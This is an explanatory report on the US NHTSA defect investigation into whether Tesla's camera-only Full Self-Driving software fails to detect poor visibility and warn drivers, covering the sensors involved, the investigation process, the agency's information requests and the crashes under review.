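# Tesla's camera-only driving system and the US investigation into how it handles poor visibility

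## Background: FSD, its sensors and how US defect investigations work

On 18 March 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US agency that investigates vehicle defects and oversees recalls, upgraded its investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software to an engineering analysis, the second and deeper stage of a defect investigation. The analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 cars, according to the NHTSA document that opened it, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). FSD steers, brakes and accelerates while a human driver supervises, and it relies on cameras alone to detect the road and anything on it. NHTSA suspects that in glare, fog or airborne dust the software can fail to detect that the cameras have lost their view, and so not warn the driver in time.

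### What FSD does and what the driver must do

Tesla first released the software as FSD Beta and now calls it Full Self-Driving (Supervised). According to the chapter *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* in the Model Y owner's manual, the driver starts a trip by entering a destination and pressing a scroll button on the steering wheel. The car then tries to drive there, following the road, stopping at lights and stop signs, turning at intersections, going round roundabouts, joining and leaving highways, and changing lanes without asking the driver to confirm. At the end it parks if it detects a suitable space. Tesla intended its older Autosteer feature for multi-lane roads with clear markings, but FSD works on any type of road, including residential streets.

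Cameras at the front, rear and both sides of the car supply images. An onboard computer runs them through neural networks (programs trained on large numbers of examples) to build a model of the surroundings, and the software plans a path through that model. Map data make the result more accurate, but the system works mainly from the images. Tesla often updates the software over the air. *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* (Nedelea) reported that the latest version, V15, was reaching early-access users in November 2026.

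While FSD is driving, the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. A cabin camera monitors whether the driver is paying attention. If the driver keeps looking away, the car gives escalating warnings, and if the driver ignores them, FSD shuts off for the rest of the trip. If the driver still doesn't take the wheel, the car sounds a continuous chime, turns on its hazard flashers and slows to a stop. Tesla counts each of these shut-offs as a "strikeout". After five strikeouts, the driver loses access to FSD for a week, but Tesla removes a strikeout if the driver goes three and a half days without another.

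The driver can end FSD at any moment by braking, steering or pressing the scroll button. FSD can also disengage by itself, for example when something obscures a camera. A chime then sounds, a message appears on the touchscreen, and the driver has to steer at once. In a separate chapter, *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations*, Tesla warns that FSD does not make the car autonomous and that rain, snow, direct sun and fog can significantly degrade its performance.

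Engineers grade driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5, and FSD is at Level 2. NHTSA's *Levels of Automation* describes the scale. At Level 1 the car helps continuously with either steering or speed. At Level 2 it helps with both, and the driver remains fully responsible for the driving. At Level 3 the car drives, but a person must take over on request. At Level 4 the system is fully responsible within a limited service area and needs no human driver. The same is true at Level 5, but on all roads and in all conditions.

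So the grade depends on who is responsible for the driving, and only loosely on how well the car drives. On an uneventful commute, an FSD car may do everything a robotaxi does, but it is still Level 2 because the person in the driver's seat is responsible for whatever happens. In August 2026, TechSpot contrasted FSD with Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, which runs Level 4 cars in mapped areas with nobody at the wheel. Tesla also has a robotaxi programme, with a version of the software that it calls FSD Unsupervised. The investigation doesn't appear to cover that version. In a July 2026 letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA defined the system under investigation as FSD Beta and FSD (Supervised), and called it a "partial automation system".

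At Level 2, the driver must be ready to take control "with or without warning", according to *Levels of Automation*, a guide from the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the US carmakers' trade group. A driver who gets no alert is therefore still responsible for the car. But the carmaker has its own duty to report and fix safety defects, and NHTSA's investigation is about that duty.

### What each sensor measures

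Cars with driver assistance or full automation carry some mix of four kinds of sensor. In sensor fusion, software combines readings from different kinds into one picture of the surroundings. Tesla's cars once carried radar and ultrasonic sensors as well as cameras, but Tesla began to drop radar in 2021.

A camera records the brightness and colour of the light arriving from each direction. None of the other sensors records colour, so only the camera can tell a red traffic light from a green one, and it is also the natural choice for reading signs and lane markings. A camera image contains no distances, so software has to infer them from how large a familiar object appears, where it meets the road surface, the difference between two overlapping views, or how the image changes as the car moves. The software then infers speed from how the estimated distance changes over time.

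Radar sends out radio waves and picks up their echoes. The delay of an echo gives the distance to an object, and the shift in its frequency gives how fast the object is approaching or receding. Both are direct measurements, so the software can use them without first identifying the object. Identification is harder because ordinary car radar produces a coarse outline at best, and it cannot detect painted lines or the colour of a light.

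Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their reflections. A pulse takes a millionth of a second to reach a wall 150 metres away and return. Lidar uses these times to build a three-dimensional map of points, which gives distance and shape directly. Some newer lidars also measure speed directly, but most do not, so the software estimates it by comparing successive scans. The software must also infer from the shape whether a cluster of points is a cyclist or a shrub.

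Ultrasonic sensors are the small discs in a car's bumpers. They send out pulses of sound too high for people to hear and time the echo, which gives the distance to the nearest obstacle within a few metres but little else. Carmakers use them mainly for parking, and they cannot detect a stopped car far down a highway.

### From a crash report to a recall

NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation (ODI) handles defect cases. It had a staff of a little over 90 when the agency published *Risk-Based Processes for Safety Defect Analysis and Management of Recalls* (2020). Vehicle owners send in more than 6,000 complaints in an average month, and manufacturers must regularly file data on deaths, injuries, property damage and warranty claims. ODI staff also follow lawsuits, news reports and social media. According to NHTSA's *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls*, no fixed number of complaints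 triggers an investigation.

NHTSA has an additional source of information on automated driving. Since 2021, its Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes that involve Level 2 driver assistance or higher automation. Four such reports led to the present investigation, but the reports are an imperfect source. In August 2025, NHTSA (2025) opened an audit of late reports from Tesla, which attributed the delays to a fault in its data collection that it said it had since fixed. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, questioned how much the public can learn from the redacted versions NHTSA releases.

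ODI staff then decide which problems deserve a formal investigation. They weigh how often a fault occurs, how badly it can hurt people, and whether a typical driver would notice it, for example from a warning light or a chime. NHTSA has published a generic version of the chart its investigators use, with five levels of frequency. A fault that can kill enters the chart's red zone at the fourth level if it gives the driver a reasonable sign of trouble, but at the second if it gives little or no sign.

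A formal case normally opens with a preliminary evaluation. ODI publishes a short document that defines the suspected defect and sends the manufacturer a letter demanding technical information, complaints and crash data. The manufacturer can present its own view, but it must answer the letter. According to NHTSA, a company that fails to respond fully and on time risks civil penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, capped at about $139 million for a related series of violations.

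NHTSA aims to finish a preliminary evaluation within eight months, but the one on FSD took seventeen, from 17 October 2024 to 18 March 2026. These dates come from the document that closed the evaluation, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). The document that opened the next stage has the same title.

If ODI needs more information, testing or analysis after that, it upgrades the case to an engineering analysis. Investigators can send more letters, including to other carmakers for comparison, have cars tested at the agency's research centre in Ohio, and call on its crash investigation teams. Some of these tools are available earlier, but ODI mostly uses them at this stage. ODI aims to finish the engineering analysis within 18 months, which for the FSD case means by September 2027. That target is not binding, and the first stage overran its target by nine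 months.

An engineering analysis can end in several ways. ODI closes the case if it does not find enough evidence of a safety defect, and reopens it only if new information appears. More often, when the evidence points to a defect, the manufacturer files a recall before NHTSA reaches a formal finding, which the agency calls an "influenced recall". If the manufacturer does not file a recall, ODI can take its evidence to a panel of agency experts. *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla's 'full self-driving' mode* (Marquette, 2026) also describes this step for the Tesla case. If the panel agrees, ODI sends the company a letter requesting a recall. Formal orders and lawsuits can follow only after that letter.

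NHTSA says it can request a recall based on either a preliminary evaluation or an engineering analysis, though a Reuters story published by KSL, *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*, described the engineering analysis as a required step. The upgrade to an engineering analysis means that ODI wanted more information than the preliminary evaluation had provided, not that it had found a defect. Most recalls happen without a formal investigation. In 2019, NHTSA oversaw 966 recalls and needed only 88 formal investigations, largely because manufacturers often agree to act once the agency raises a problem.

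### What the law means by a safety defect

US law defines a defect loosely. Under the statute, which NHTSA quotes in its booklet for vehicle owners, *Motor Vehicle Safety Defects and Recalls*, the term includes "any defect in performance, construction, a component, or material", which is nearly circular. The real test is whether the defect relates to safety, meaning that it creates an unreasonable risk of a crash, or of death or injury if a crash happens. The law sets no numerical threshold for "unreasonable".

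The booklet counts windshield wipers that do not work properly as a safety defect, but not a broken air conditioner. In a consumer alert, NHTSA told owners that manufacturers must recall a car for a problem "governed by software", just as for a mechanical or electrical one, if it poses an unreasonable risk. Failure to meet a federal safety standard is a separate ground for a recall, so NHTSA can pursue a safety defect without showing that the car violates any standard.

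The manufacturer has the first duty to act. It must file a defect report within five working days of when it knew, or should have known, of a safety defect, and notify owners within 60 days of filing the report. The remedy is free to the owner and can be a repair, a replacement or a refund. For a software fault, the repair may be just an over-the-air update.

If the manufacturer denies that there is a defect, the government has to show that one exists. Under the U.S. Code, the Secretary of Transportation, whose department includes NHTSA, can make a final decision that there is a defect only after giving the company a chance to present its side. The government can then order a recall, which the company can challenge in a federal district court. The Attorney General can also sue there to enforce the law. While such a case is pending, the Secretary may order the company to send owners a provisional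 notice, which must state that the government has decided there is a defect and that the company is contesting the decision.

In court, NHTSA has to prove that the defect exists and that it relates to safety, with evidence that outweighs the manufacturer's.

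## What NHTSA alleges: the March 2026 analysis and the July 2026 letter

NHTSA has narrowed its description of the suspected defect since it opened the case in October 2024. It first suspected that FSD's "engineering controls" failed to react appropriately to reduced visibility. In March 2026, it pointed to one part of the software, the degradation detection system, which Tesla built to recognise when the cameras can't see well enough and to warn the driver.

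### How the alleged defect narrowed

If FSD drove into fog at highway speed, NHTSA could have faulted almost anything the car then did wrong under the 2024 wording, such as keeping up its speed or hitting a stopped truck. *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), NHTSA's first letter of questions to Tesla, was just as broad, defining the defect as a failure to "fully detect or respond appropriately to" such conditions. The 2026 wording focuses on whether the software registered that the fog had degraded its view and whether it warned the driver appropriately.

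While the allegation became narrower, the number of cars and crashes grew.

| | October 2024 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected failure | Engineering controls do not react appropriately to reduced visibility | Degradation detection system does not detect a degraded state and warn the driver appropriately |
| Cars (estimate) | 2,410,002 | 3,203,754 |
| Model years | 2016 to 2024 | 2016 to 2026 |
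| Crashes | 4 | 9 |
| Deaths | 1 | 1 |
| Injuries | 1 | 1 |
| Further incidents to analyse | None | 6 |

The later estimate covers two more model years. The five extra crashes added no deaths or injuries to the count. NHTSA learned of two of the nine crashes from the manufacturer and seven from Standing General Order reports or the media. None came from car owners. NHTSA's *Opening Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026), the list of owner complaints behind the upgrade, is empty. This is only weak evidence that the problem is rare, because a driver who crashes in glare without a warning may blame the sun and cannot know what the software had registered. Tesla holds the logs that would show this, so much of the case consists of NHTSA asking Tesla for data.

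The narrower allegation, that the warning fails, is probably easier to prove than the claim that FSD responds badly to fog. NHTSA mainly needs a record of when the view deteriorated and when the alert came, whereas the broader claim would require it to decide how well a driver-assistance system should drive in fog while a human supervises. A missing warning also counts heavily in the chart that NHTSA's investigators use to rank faults. However, the narrower allegation could lead to a limited remedy, such as a better alert that relies on the same cameras. NHTSA still plans to evaluate how FSD itself performs in degraded conditions.

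### Why the camera-only design still matters

NHTSA does not allege that the lack of radar is the defect. It does not claim in either the March documents or the July letter that a car needs radar to be safe, or that Tesla broke a rule by removing it.

But according to NHTSA, Tesla developed the warning system when it began to move from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021, and sent it to existing and new cars in a software update. A car with radar may still be able to measure the distance to the vehicle ahead when glare washes out the camera image. FSD has no other kind of sensor to fall back on, so the driver has to take over when the cameras lose their view. A driver who doesn't know that this has happened may take over too late.

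NHTSA also wrote that its findings include information on the limitations of camera-only perception. It has published little of that information beyond saying that the system's performance "degrades significantly" in conditions such as glare, fog and dust.

### What NHTSA had found by March 2026

In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash, or both. NHTSA has not published how many crashes involved no alert, how many involved a late one, or how many seconds before the crash the late alerts came. A late alert may help the driver little more than no alert, because a car at 70 miles an hour covers about 31 metres every second, and someone who has been watching the car drive itself needs time to look, understand and brake.

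Tesla's answers during the preliminary evaluation revealed more crashes in similar surroundings. Again, FSD either did not detect that its view had degraded or did not alert the driver in time. According to NHTSA, in each of these additional crashes FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead in its path or never detected it. The alleged failures therefore involved detecting traffic as well as warning the driver.

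NHTSA extended its concern to the warning system "both as originally deployed and later updated". Including the updated version matters because Tesla, which began developing an update in June 2024, could argue that the update fixed the problem. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time, which suggests it would have made no difference in the other six.

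NHTSA has less evidence on the updated version than on the original, however. In March 2026 it did not yet know when Tesla had sent out the update or which cars had it. The engineering analysis is partly meant to find that out and to determine which cars can run the update.

### What counts as reduced visibility

NHTSA defines reduced visibility conditions as circumstances, such as airborne obscurants or light sources, that the car "cannot clear" and that keep the system from properly classifying objects or the path ahead. In a footnote, the agency excludes ordinary rain, which the wipers can clear, and darkness, which the headlights can clear. It says the car may also be able to cope with light shining into a camera by adjusting the exposure.

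So a night drive in drizzle does not count, even though a human driver would see less than usual. Low sun on a clear evening counts if adjusting the exposure isn't enough. NHTSA sets no threshold in metres because it judges a condition by its effect on the system. It wrote "general rain", which suggests a downpour too heavy for the wipers would still count.

The line about exposure may matter for Tesla. According to NHTSA, Tesla has said publicly, including in an April 2025 earnings call, that a new way of handling camera data eliminates the degradation that glare causes. If Tesla can show this, glare would no longer meet the definition in cars with the new method, though fog and dust still would.

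NHTSA kept this definition from its first letter but changed which crashes Tesla has to report. In 2024, it asked for crashes in reduced visibility, "including" conditions that the car had detected or that consumers had alleged. If the suspected defect made the software miss the fog and nobody complained, the crash would fit neither category. In 2026, NHTSA added conditions that someone identified in an assessment after the crash. It also shortened the time window, so a crash now counts if FSD was on at any point in the 15 seconds before it began, rather than 30. This excludes a crash in which the driver took control 20 seconds before it began.

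### "Radar Saves Us" and the change of 2021

On 2 July 2026, Tanya Topka, the director of ODI, sent Tesla 24 numbered requests, most of them in several parts. The first letter had seven. NHTSA asked for drafts as well as finished documents, and for each file's author, creation date and history of changes. These details could show what people at Tesla knew about the cameras' limits and when they knew it.

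Request 4 concerns an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which Tesla gave NHTSA during the preliminary evaluation. NHTSA wrote that the document appears "particularly relevant" to design changes in the degradation detection system and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system, including in the conditions of the nine crashes. NHTSA asked Tesla for the emails, meeting notes and chat messages in which staff discussed the document, the test records behind it, and an explanation of how it relates to any design change that affects the alleged defect.

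The document's contents are not public. *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe*, a July 2026 article on the electric-vehicle news site Electrek, acknowledged this but inferred from the document's title that it "almost certainly" contains an analysis by Tesla in which radar, alone or combined with cameras, catches situations that cameras miss. That title would also fit an engineer's plea to keep radar, a study of one narrow situation, or a joke. NHTSA's description is better evidence, because the agency has the document and connects it to the limits of cameras. Even so, nothing public shows that radar would have prevented any of the nine crashes.

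A car can pose an unreasonable risk, and so be defective, without its maker knowing. Electrek therefore overstated the role of Tesla's knowledge when it also argued that proof of it would make the difference between a design choice and a defect. Tesla's knowledge matters more for whether the company met its separate duty to report a defect in time. A damaging internal document could still help NHTSA prove the risk if it contained test results.

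In request 5, NHTSA asks for any validation work in reduced visibility that Tesla did before or after it moved to cameras alone in 2021, and for comparisons between versions of the system. A test of the same car in the same fog with and without radar would be the most direct evidence of what Tesla gave up by dropping radar, if Tesla ever ran one. NHTSA also asks Tesla to define "regressions", a term Tesla often uses as a measure of performance in its internal documents, and to say whether the definition has changed over time. In ordinary software engineering, a regression is a change that makes something work worse than before, but NHTSA doesn't assume that Tesla uses the word this way.

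For request 6, Tesla has to describe the part that cameras and other sensors played in each version of FSD's detection and response from 2020 to 2026. The starting year matters because Tesla's cars still used radar in 2020. In request 8, NHTSA then asks for performance figures for the hardware that Tesla names in its answer to request 6:

- the greatest distance at which the system detects an object;
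- the greatest distance at which it classifies the object, meaning that it works out what the object is;
- how accurately it measures relative speed.

NHTSA wants each figure for clear conditions, fog, smoke, and glare or direct sunlight. If Tesla has no such measurements, it must supply comparable test data, and if it has neither, it must explain how it expects performance to differ from the ideal. Full answers would allow a comparison of the cameras and the old radar in bad visibility. The list includes smoke instead of airborne dust, which was one of the conditions in the crashes under investigation.

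### How long the warning takes

Request 7 comes closest to the alleged defect. NHTSA asks Tesla to sort reduced visibility conditions into those in which FSD recognises the problem and stays on, those in which it recognises the problem and hands control to the driver, and those it cannot recognise at all. Where FSD hands over control, NHTSA wants to know how much time passes:

- from when the obscurity first comes into view until the system recognises it;
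- from that recognition until the system decides whether to stay on;
- from the first detection until the driver gets an alert;
- from the alert until FSD disengages.

A delay at any of these points can make a warning come too late, and each would need a different remedy. Tesla has to improve its detection if the software is slow to recognise fog, but may only need to change a threshold if the software recognises fog quickly and then waits to alert the driver. NHTSA also asks whether the car brakes, slows or steers at or before the handover, which matters because slowing down gives the driver more time.

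Request 9 would let NHTSA check Tesla's general description against real crashes. For each crash, Tesla must give the number and type of visibility alerts during the drive, the time between the last alert and the crash, and the speed at impact, along with video and logs. Under Request 2, Tesla must report the miles its cars have driven each month since July 2024 with FSD, with other driver-assistance features and by hand. NHTSA needs these figures to judge whether nine crashes are many or few.

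Several other requests concern the warning software and Tesla's changes to it, including a 2024 change that made one alert less noticeable. In request 11, NHTSA asks Tesla whether it plans to file a safety recall for each change and, if not, why.

In request 16, NHTSA asks what Tesla has done since April 2023 to reduce false alarms, in which the car brakes or slows for poor visibility that isn't there, and whether those changes affected the number of missed detections. A less sensitive system annoys drivers less often but also misses more real fog. On the day of the letter, NHTSA closed an older evaluation of unexpected deceleration, citing a low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). If Tesla reduced unwanted braking but increased missed detections, it may have replaced a smaller danger with a larger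 one. Tesla's answer to request 16 should show whether it did.

### Fifteen public statements

A late warning is less dangerous if the driver is already watching the road, so in request 12 NHTSA asks about what Tesla tells drivers to expect. It lists 15 public statements: one from Tesla's website, ten from its X account and four from its chief executive, Elon Musk. For each, Tesla must say whether the statement matches what FSD is designed to do and what it has done in testing or on the road, whether the statement implies more automation than FSD has, and whether Tesla has revised or clarified it or plans to.

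Some of the statements are about visibility. Tesla posted that "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions", in reply to a video of the software operating in poor visibility. Musk posted that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", in reply to a post about FSD struggling in fog, rain and direct sunlight. These claims are hard to reconcile with the warnings about bad weather and direct sun in Tesla's own manual.

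Other statements concern the driver's attention. When a user asked whether texting while driving was possible with a new version of FSD, Musk replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". Musk also shared a video in which a driver makes and drinks an espresso, leans the seat back until the steering wheel is out of reach, and talks about taking a nap. Tesla advertised a subscription to FSD as a way to turn the owner's car into a robotaxi "under your supervision".

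Tesla can point to disclaimers such as the footnote to its website slogan, "Drives for You", which states in smaller print that the car requires active supervision and is not autonomous. Tesla made a similar defence in April 2024, when it briefed NHTSA on its free trial of FSD and stressed the warnings in its manual, on its touchscreen and in a YouTube video. Gregory Magno, a division chief at ODI, was not satisfied. In a May 2024 email, which NHTSA attached to its first letter, he listed seven posts by Tesla that seemed to endorse inattentive driving or to treat FSD as a chauffeur. The YouTube video had about 212,500 views, while one of the posts, which shared a video of a driver who admitted not watching the surroundings, had 16 million.

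Magno asked Tesla to make its public messages consistent with its instructions, but Tesla and Musk kept posting similar messages. All 14 posts in the 2026 letter came after the seven in Magno's email, judging by X's sequential post numbers. In a partly redacted 2025 email, Topka raised a related concern about a function that would recommend FSD to drivers the car presumed to be drowsy. Such drivers may be the least able to supervise it. Topka also asked whether the function was related to an August 2025 public statement that an update would reduce the need for driver attention. A post by Musk with nearly the same wording is among the 15.

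The statements are relevant to how much a reasonable driver would rely on a warning, and so to how much harm a missing warning could do. They don't prove that the warning system is defective or show that any of the drivers in the nine crashes had read them.

### What drivers do while FSD drives

NHTSA suspects that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for stepping in. The remaining requests follow from that suspicion. In request 13, NHTSA asks Tesla to describe every alert about reduced visibility, including its colour, font size, loudness and duration, the confidence threshold for showing it, and whether the driver can swipe it away. It also asks for any studies of human behaviour that Tesla used in the design.

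In requests 18 and 19, NHTSA asks how Tesla informs customers about FSD's limits in poor visibility, and how well customers' expectations match what the system can do. Request 20 requires Tesla to identify every acceptable position for the driver's hands and every acceptable activity while FSD is on. Under request 21, Tesla must explain how those positions and activities affect the driver's ability to intervene, and supply its data on reaction times. A short list will conflict with Tesla's own advertising, while a long one will require Tesla to show that a driver who is doing those things can still take over in time.

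Requests 22 and 23 concern what NHTSA calls the "human perception-action loop". A person driving by hand constantly sees, acts and sees the result, for example when a small turn of the wheel moves the car within its lane. With FSD on, the driver only watches. NHTSA asks how Tesla keeps drivers engaged, including when the attention monitoring isn't alerting them. It also asks, in request 24, which forms of misuse Tesla considered when it developed FSD and what it did to discourage them.

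The driver of a Level 2 car remains responsible even without an alert, and Tesla will probably argue this. But it is a weak answer to the alleged defect, because Tesla installed a system to tell drivers when the cameras cannot see, and drivers who get no alert may reasonably assume that the cameras can see.

### Deadlines, secrecy and the state of the case

NHTSA set a deadline of 12 August 2026. On 5 August, the last day the letter allowed, Tesla asked for an extension, saying it needed six more weeks to find and compile the material. The next day, according to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026), the agency gave Tesla until 23 September to answer eight requests (3, 4, 5, 9, 10, 11, 13 and 16). The later date applied to "Radar Saves Us", the validation work from around 2021 and the detailed crash records. The original deadline still applied to the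 other 16 requests, including those on detection distances and public statements.

If Tesla doesn't answer the letter fully and on time, it risks the standard daily civil penalties, though a single continuing violation would take more than 13 years to reach the cap. NHTSA can also ask a court for an order against the company.

The public may never see most of the answers. When Tesla replied to the first letter, it asked NHTSA to keep all the marked material confidential "in perpetuity". Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), dated 18 December, argues that competitors could use the material to improve their own cars and that "nefarious actors" could use it to smear the brand. It also cites a 2019 Supreme Court decision, *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. The test in the passage Tesla quotes does not consider the public's interest in road safety. It treats commercial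 information as confidential if the owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy.

Tesla had made a similar request nine days earlier, in its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024) about one of the crashes. It also asked NHTSA to withhold all its answers about its robotaxis. According to Reuters' *Tesla wants US to withhold all answers on robotaxi deployment* (2025), NHTSA responded that federal law restricts its ability to release what companies label as confidential. A company that claims confidentiality for part of an answer must normally supply a redacted version for the public, but a claim that covers the whole answer leaves little to publish. According to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025), Tesla claimed confidentiality for its entire reply to that email during the preliminary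 evaluation, so no public version exists.

By early December 2026, both deadlines had passed. No reply from Tesla to the July letter had appeared in public, and NHTSA had not announced a recall request or a decision to close the case. Tesla may still have replied, given how it has handled its earlier replies.

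## The fatal Arizona crash and the other crashes under review

One of the nine crashes was fatal. In November 2023, a Tesla Model Y with FSD engaged hit and killed Johna Story, 71, on Interstate 17 near Rimrock, Arizona, about 100 miles north of Phoenix. This crash is the best documented of the nine, partly because Bloomberg obtained videos and photos through public-records requests.

### The crash on Interstate 17

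The Arizona Department of Public Safety said the crash happened just after 5 pm on 27 November, according to CTV News' *U.S. to probe Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' system after pedestrian killed*. The sun is close to the horizon at that time. Two other vehicles had collided and blocked the left lane, and two people in a Toyota 4Runner, including Story, stopped and got out to direct traffic. A red 2021 Model Y then hit the 4Runner and Story, who died at the scene. Transport Topics' *Tesla settles lawsuit tied to fatal 2023 FSD crash in Arizona* reports that the Tesla was travelling at high speed but gives no figure.

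Footage from the Tesla became public in June 2025. According to Carscoops, direct sunlight on the horizon obscures the road as the car approaches the crash, though the video also contains warning signs. Axios (2025) took the footage as an illustration of how sun or dust can blind FSD. That is a fair reading, but the footage is evidence only that the camera had a poor view. To settle the defect case, NHTSA needs the car's logs to determine whether the software failed to register the problem or to alert the driver.

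The police did not charge the driver. Raul Garcia, a police spokesman, explained that the sun had been in the driver's eyes. He also said that glare had contributed to the first collision, according to a post on an Arizona cycling-law blog, *NHTSA's investigation into Tesla "full self-driving" has link to Arizona*. The blogger argued that anyone who can't see must slow down, whether a person or a computer is driving. The state's crash record, however, faults the driver for "speed too fast for conditions". FSD normally controls the speed when it is on, but at Level 2 the driver is still responsible for it.

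Michael Brooks, who runs the nonprofit Center for Auto Safety, thought the federal case differed from NHTSA's earlier investigation of Autopilot, Tesla's simpler driver-assistance system. In that investigation, he told reporters in 2024, the agency had been "putting the onus on the driver rather than the car". The new case is about what the car can detect, even when the driver is paying attention.

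The Arizona crash complicates both sides' arguments. Sun glare degraded the camera's view and also dazzled the driver, who was supposed to step in, so the driver may have failed for the same reason as the software. An earlier warning could not have cleared the driver's view, but it might have prompted the driver to brake. However, glare had just contributed to another collision at the same spot, so a person driving the Tesla manually might have crashed too.

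### Two dates, a late report and a settlement

NHTSA dates the crash to 28 November, a day later than the police do. Time zones could explain the difference. Arizona is seven hours behind universal time in November, so just after 5 pm there is just after midnight the next day in universal time. Lambert (2026), in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, found that Tesla's crash reports log times in universal time. However, NHTSA's guide to the data fields, *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* (2025), defines the incident time as local time. If Tesla entered universal time anyway, both dates refer to the same moment, but this is an inference.

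Tesla reported the crash to NHTSA on 27 June 2024, seven months after it happened and a day before the company began work on an update to its warning software. The reporting deadline runs from when a company learns of a crash, so the gap alone does not prove that Tesla broke the rules.

Story's daughter sued both Tesla and the driver. In 2026, her lawyer, Dustin Birch, told Bloomberg that the case had recently settled and that his client was "happy to put this behind her". The parties did not disclose the terms. The settlement does not resolve whether FSD was defective, and the evidence will not come out at a trial.

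### The other crashes

NHTSA opened its case in October 2024 with four crashes, including the one in Arizona. Details of the other three in this table come from the Tom's Guide article *Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' mode now under federal investigation after fatal crash*.

| Date | Place | Car | Condition | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Rimrock, Arizona | 2021 Model Y | Sun glare | One death |
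| January 2024 | California | Model 3 | Dust | Not fatal |
| March 2024 | Virginia | Model 3 | Cloudy | Not fatal |
| May 2024 | Ohio | Model 3 | Fog | Not fatal |

One of the three Model 3 crashes injured someone, but the NHTSA document that opened the case doesn't identify which one. The January date is also uncertain, because Engadget's *Tesla's FSD is under federal investigation after four reduced-visibility crashes* places all three crashes between March and May.

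The Virginia entry looks out of place because an overcast sky does not normally blind a camera. The reporting form probably explains this. It has a box for fog or smoke but none for glare or dust, and "cloudy" means only that clouds hid the sun. NHTSA presumably had another reason to include the crash, perhaps from the written narrative, which the public can't read. A company can also truthfully tick "clear" on the form for a crash in blinding sun, so anyone who searches the public data by weather for glare crashes will miss it.

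The Ohio crash on NHTSA's list is probably one that the driver, Craig Doty II, made public. This is an inference from the matching state, month and weather. On the morning of 8 May 2024, Doty was using FSD in heavy fog in Camden, Ohio, as his Tesla approached a railway crossing where a freight train was passing. The car did not slow down, according to The Independent's *Tesla owner says car in 'full self-driving mode' failed*. At the last moment it veered right, hit the crossing arm and skidded off the road. A crash report that Doty obtained from Tesla and gave to NBC News put the car's speed at around 60 mph in a 55 mph zone, NBC San Diego reported.

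Doty took responsibility and said he may have become complacent. He also said the car was usually "more cautious than I would be as a driver". He trusted FSD because it had done well on many drives, and he had little reason to expect it to miss a train. In its first letter to Tesla, NHTSA raised a related concern that drivers may not know they must decide for themselves whether conditions are suitable for FSD.

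### How NHTSA counts nine crashes and six more incidents

Seven of the nine crashes came from Standing General Order reports or the media, and two from Tesla. NHTSA lists only seven report numbers for them:

| Group | Report numbers | Details in the investigation documents |
|---|---|---|
| First four crashes | 13781-7181, 13781-7381, 13781-7767, 13781-8004 | Glare, fog or airborne dust; one death and one injury |
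| Three crashes added by March 2026 | 13781-7964, 13781-8977, 13781-9267 | No individual description |
| Two crashes from the manufacturer | None listed | No individual description |
| Six later incidents, outside the nine | 13781-11937, 13781-13211, 13781-13569, 13781-13633, 13781-13693, 13781-13788 | "Recent" and "potentially related" |

NHTSA's investigation documents do not link the first four report numbers to locations, but anyone can look up the numbers in the agency's public crash file, which normally gives a city and state for each report.

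The two crashes without numbers may have been too minor for a mandatory report. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* now requires a company to report a Level 2 crash only if the system was on within 30 seconds of the crash and the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an air bag or involved a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. A crash in which a car slides off a foggy road into a fence may not meet these criteria, but it can still be good evidence of a failed warning, since whether anyone gets hurt is often a matter of luck.

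Some news reports give two injuries for the nine crashes, probably because NHTSA's table lists two "injury incidents", though it lists only one injury and one death. The figures are consistent if the fatal crash also counts as an injury incident and the one injury happened in another crash. NHTSA's 2024 table listed the same death and injury under a single injury incident, so the agency seems to have changed how it counts these incidents.

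NHTSA has yet to decide whether the six later incidents belong with the nine. It gave no date, place, weather or injury for any of the six in the document that opened the engineering analysis. On 2 December 2025, it had asked Tesla for data on 22 reported incidents, and on 3 March 2026, about two weeks before it opened the analysis, it asked for data on eight. The six may come from those batches. If so, NHTSA examined many more crashes than it has linked to the suspected defect, which would suggest that it was selective.

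As with its earlier replies, Tesla asked NHTSA to keep confidential the data it had marked on the 22 incidents and on the eight.

### Redactions and missing reports

NHTSA's public crash file includes the month, city, state, model and road type for each report. But a company can ask NHTSA to withhold three fields: the software version, whether the car was within the conditions the system was designed for, and the narrative of the crash. Tesla withholds the narrative on 99.9% of its reports, according to Lambert, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota withhold almost none.

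An outsider would need these fields to extend NHTSA's list. Without the software version, it is hard to tell FSD from Autopilot, let alone an old version of the visibility warning from a new one. A glare crash looks like any other crash on a clear day if the narrative is missing. Hill and Parkinson had this problem in November 2026, when they reported on three more fatal crashes but could describe the system involved only as Autopilot or FSD. No public information links those three crashes to poor visibility.

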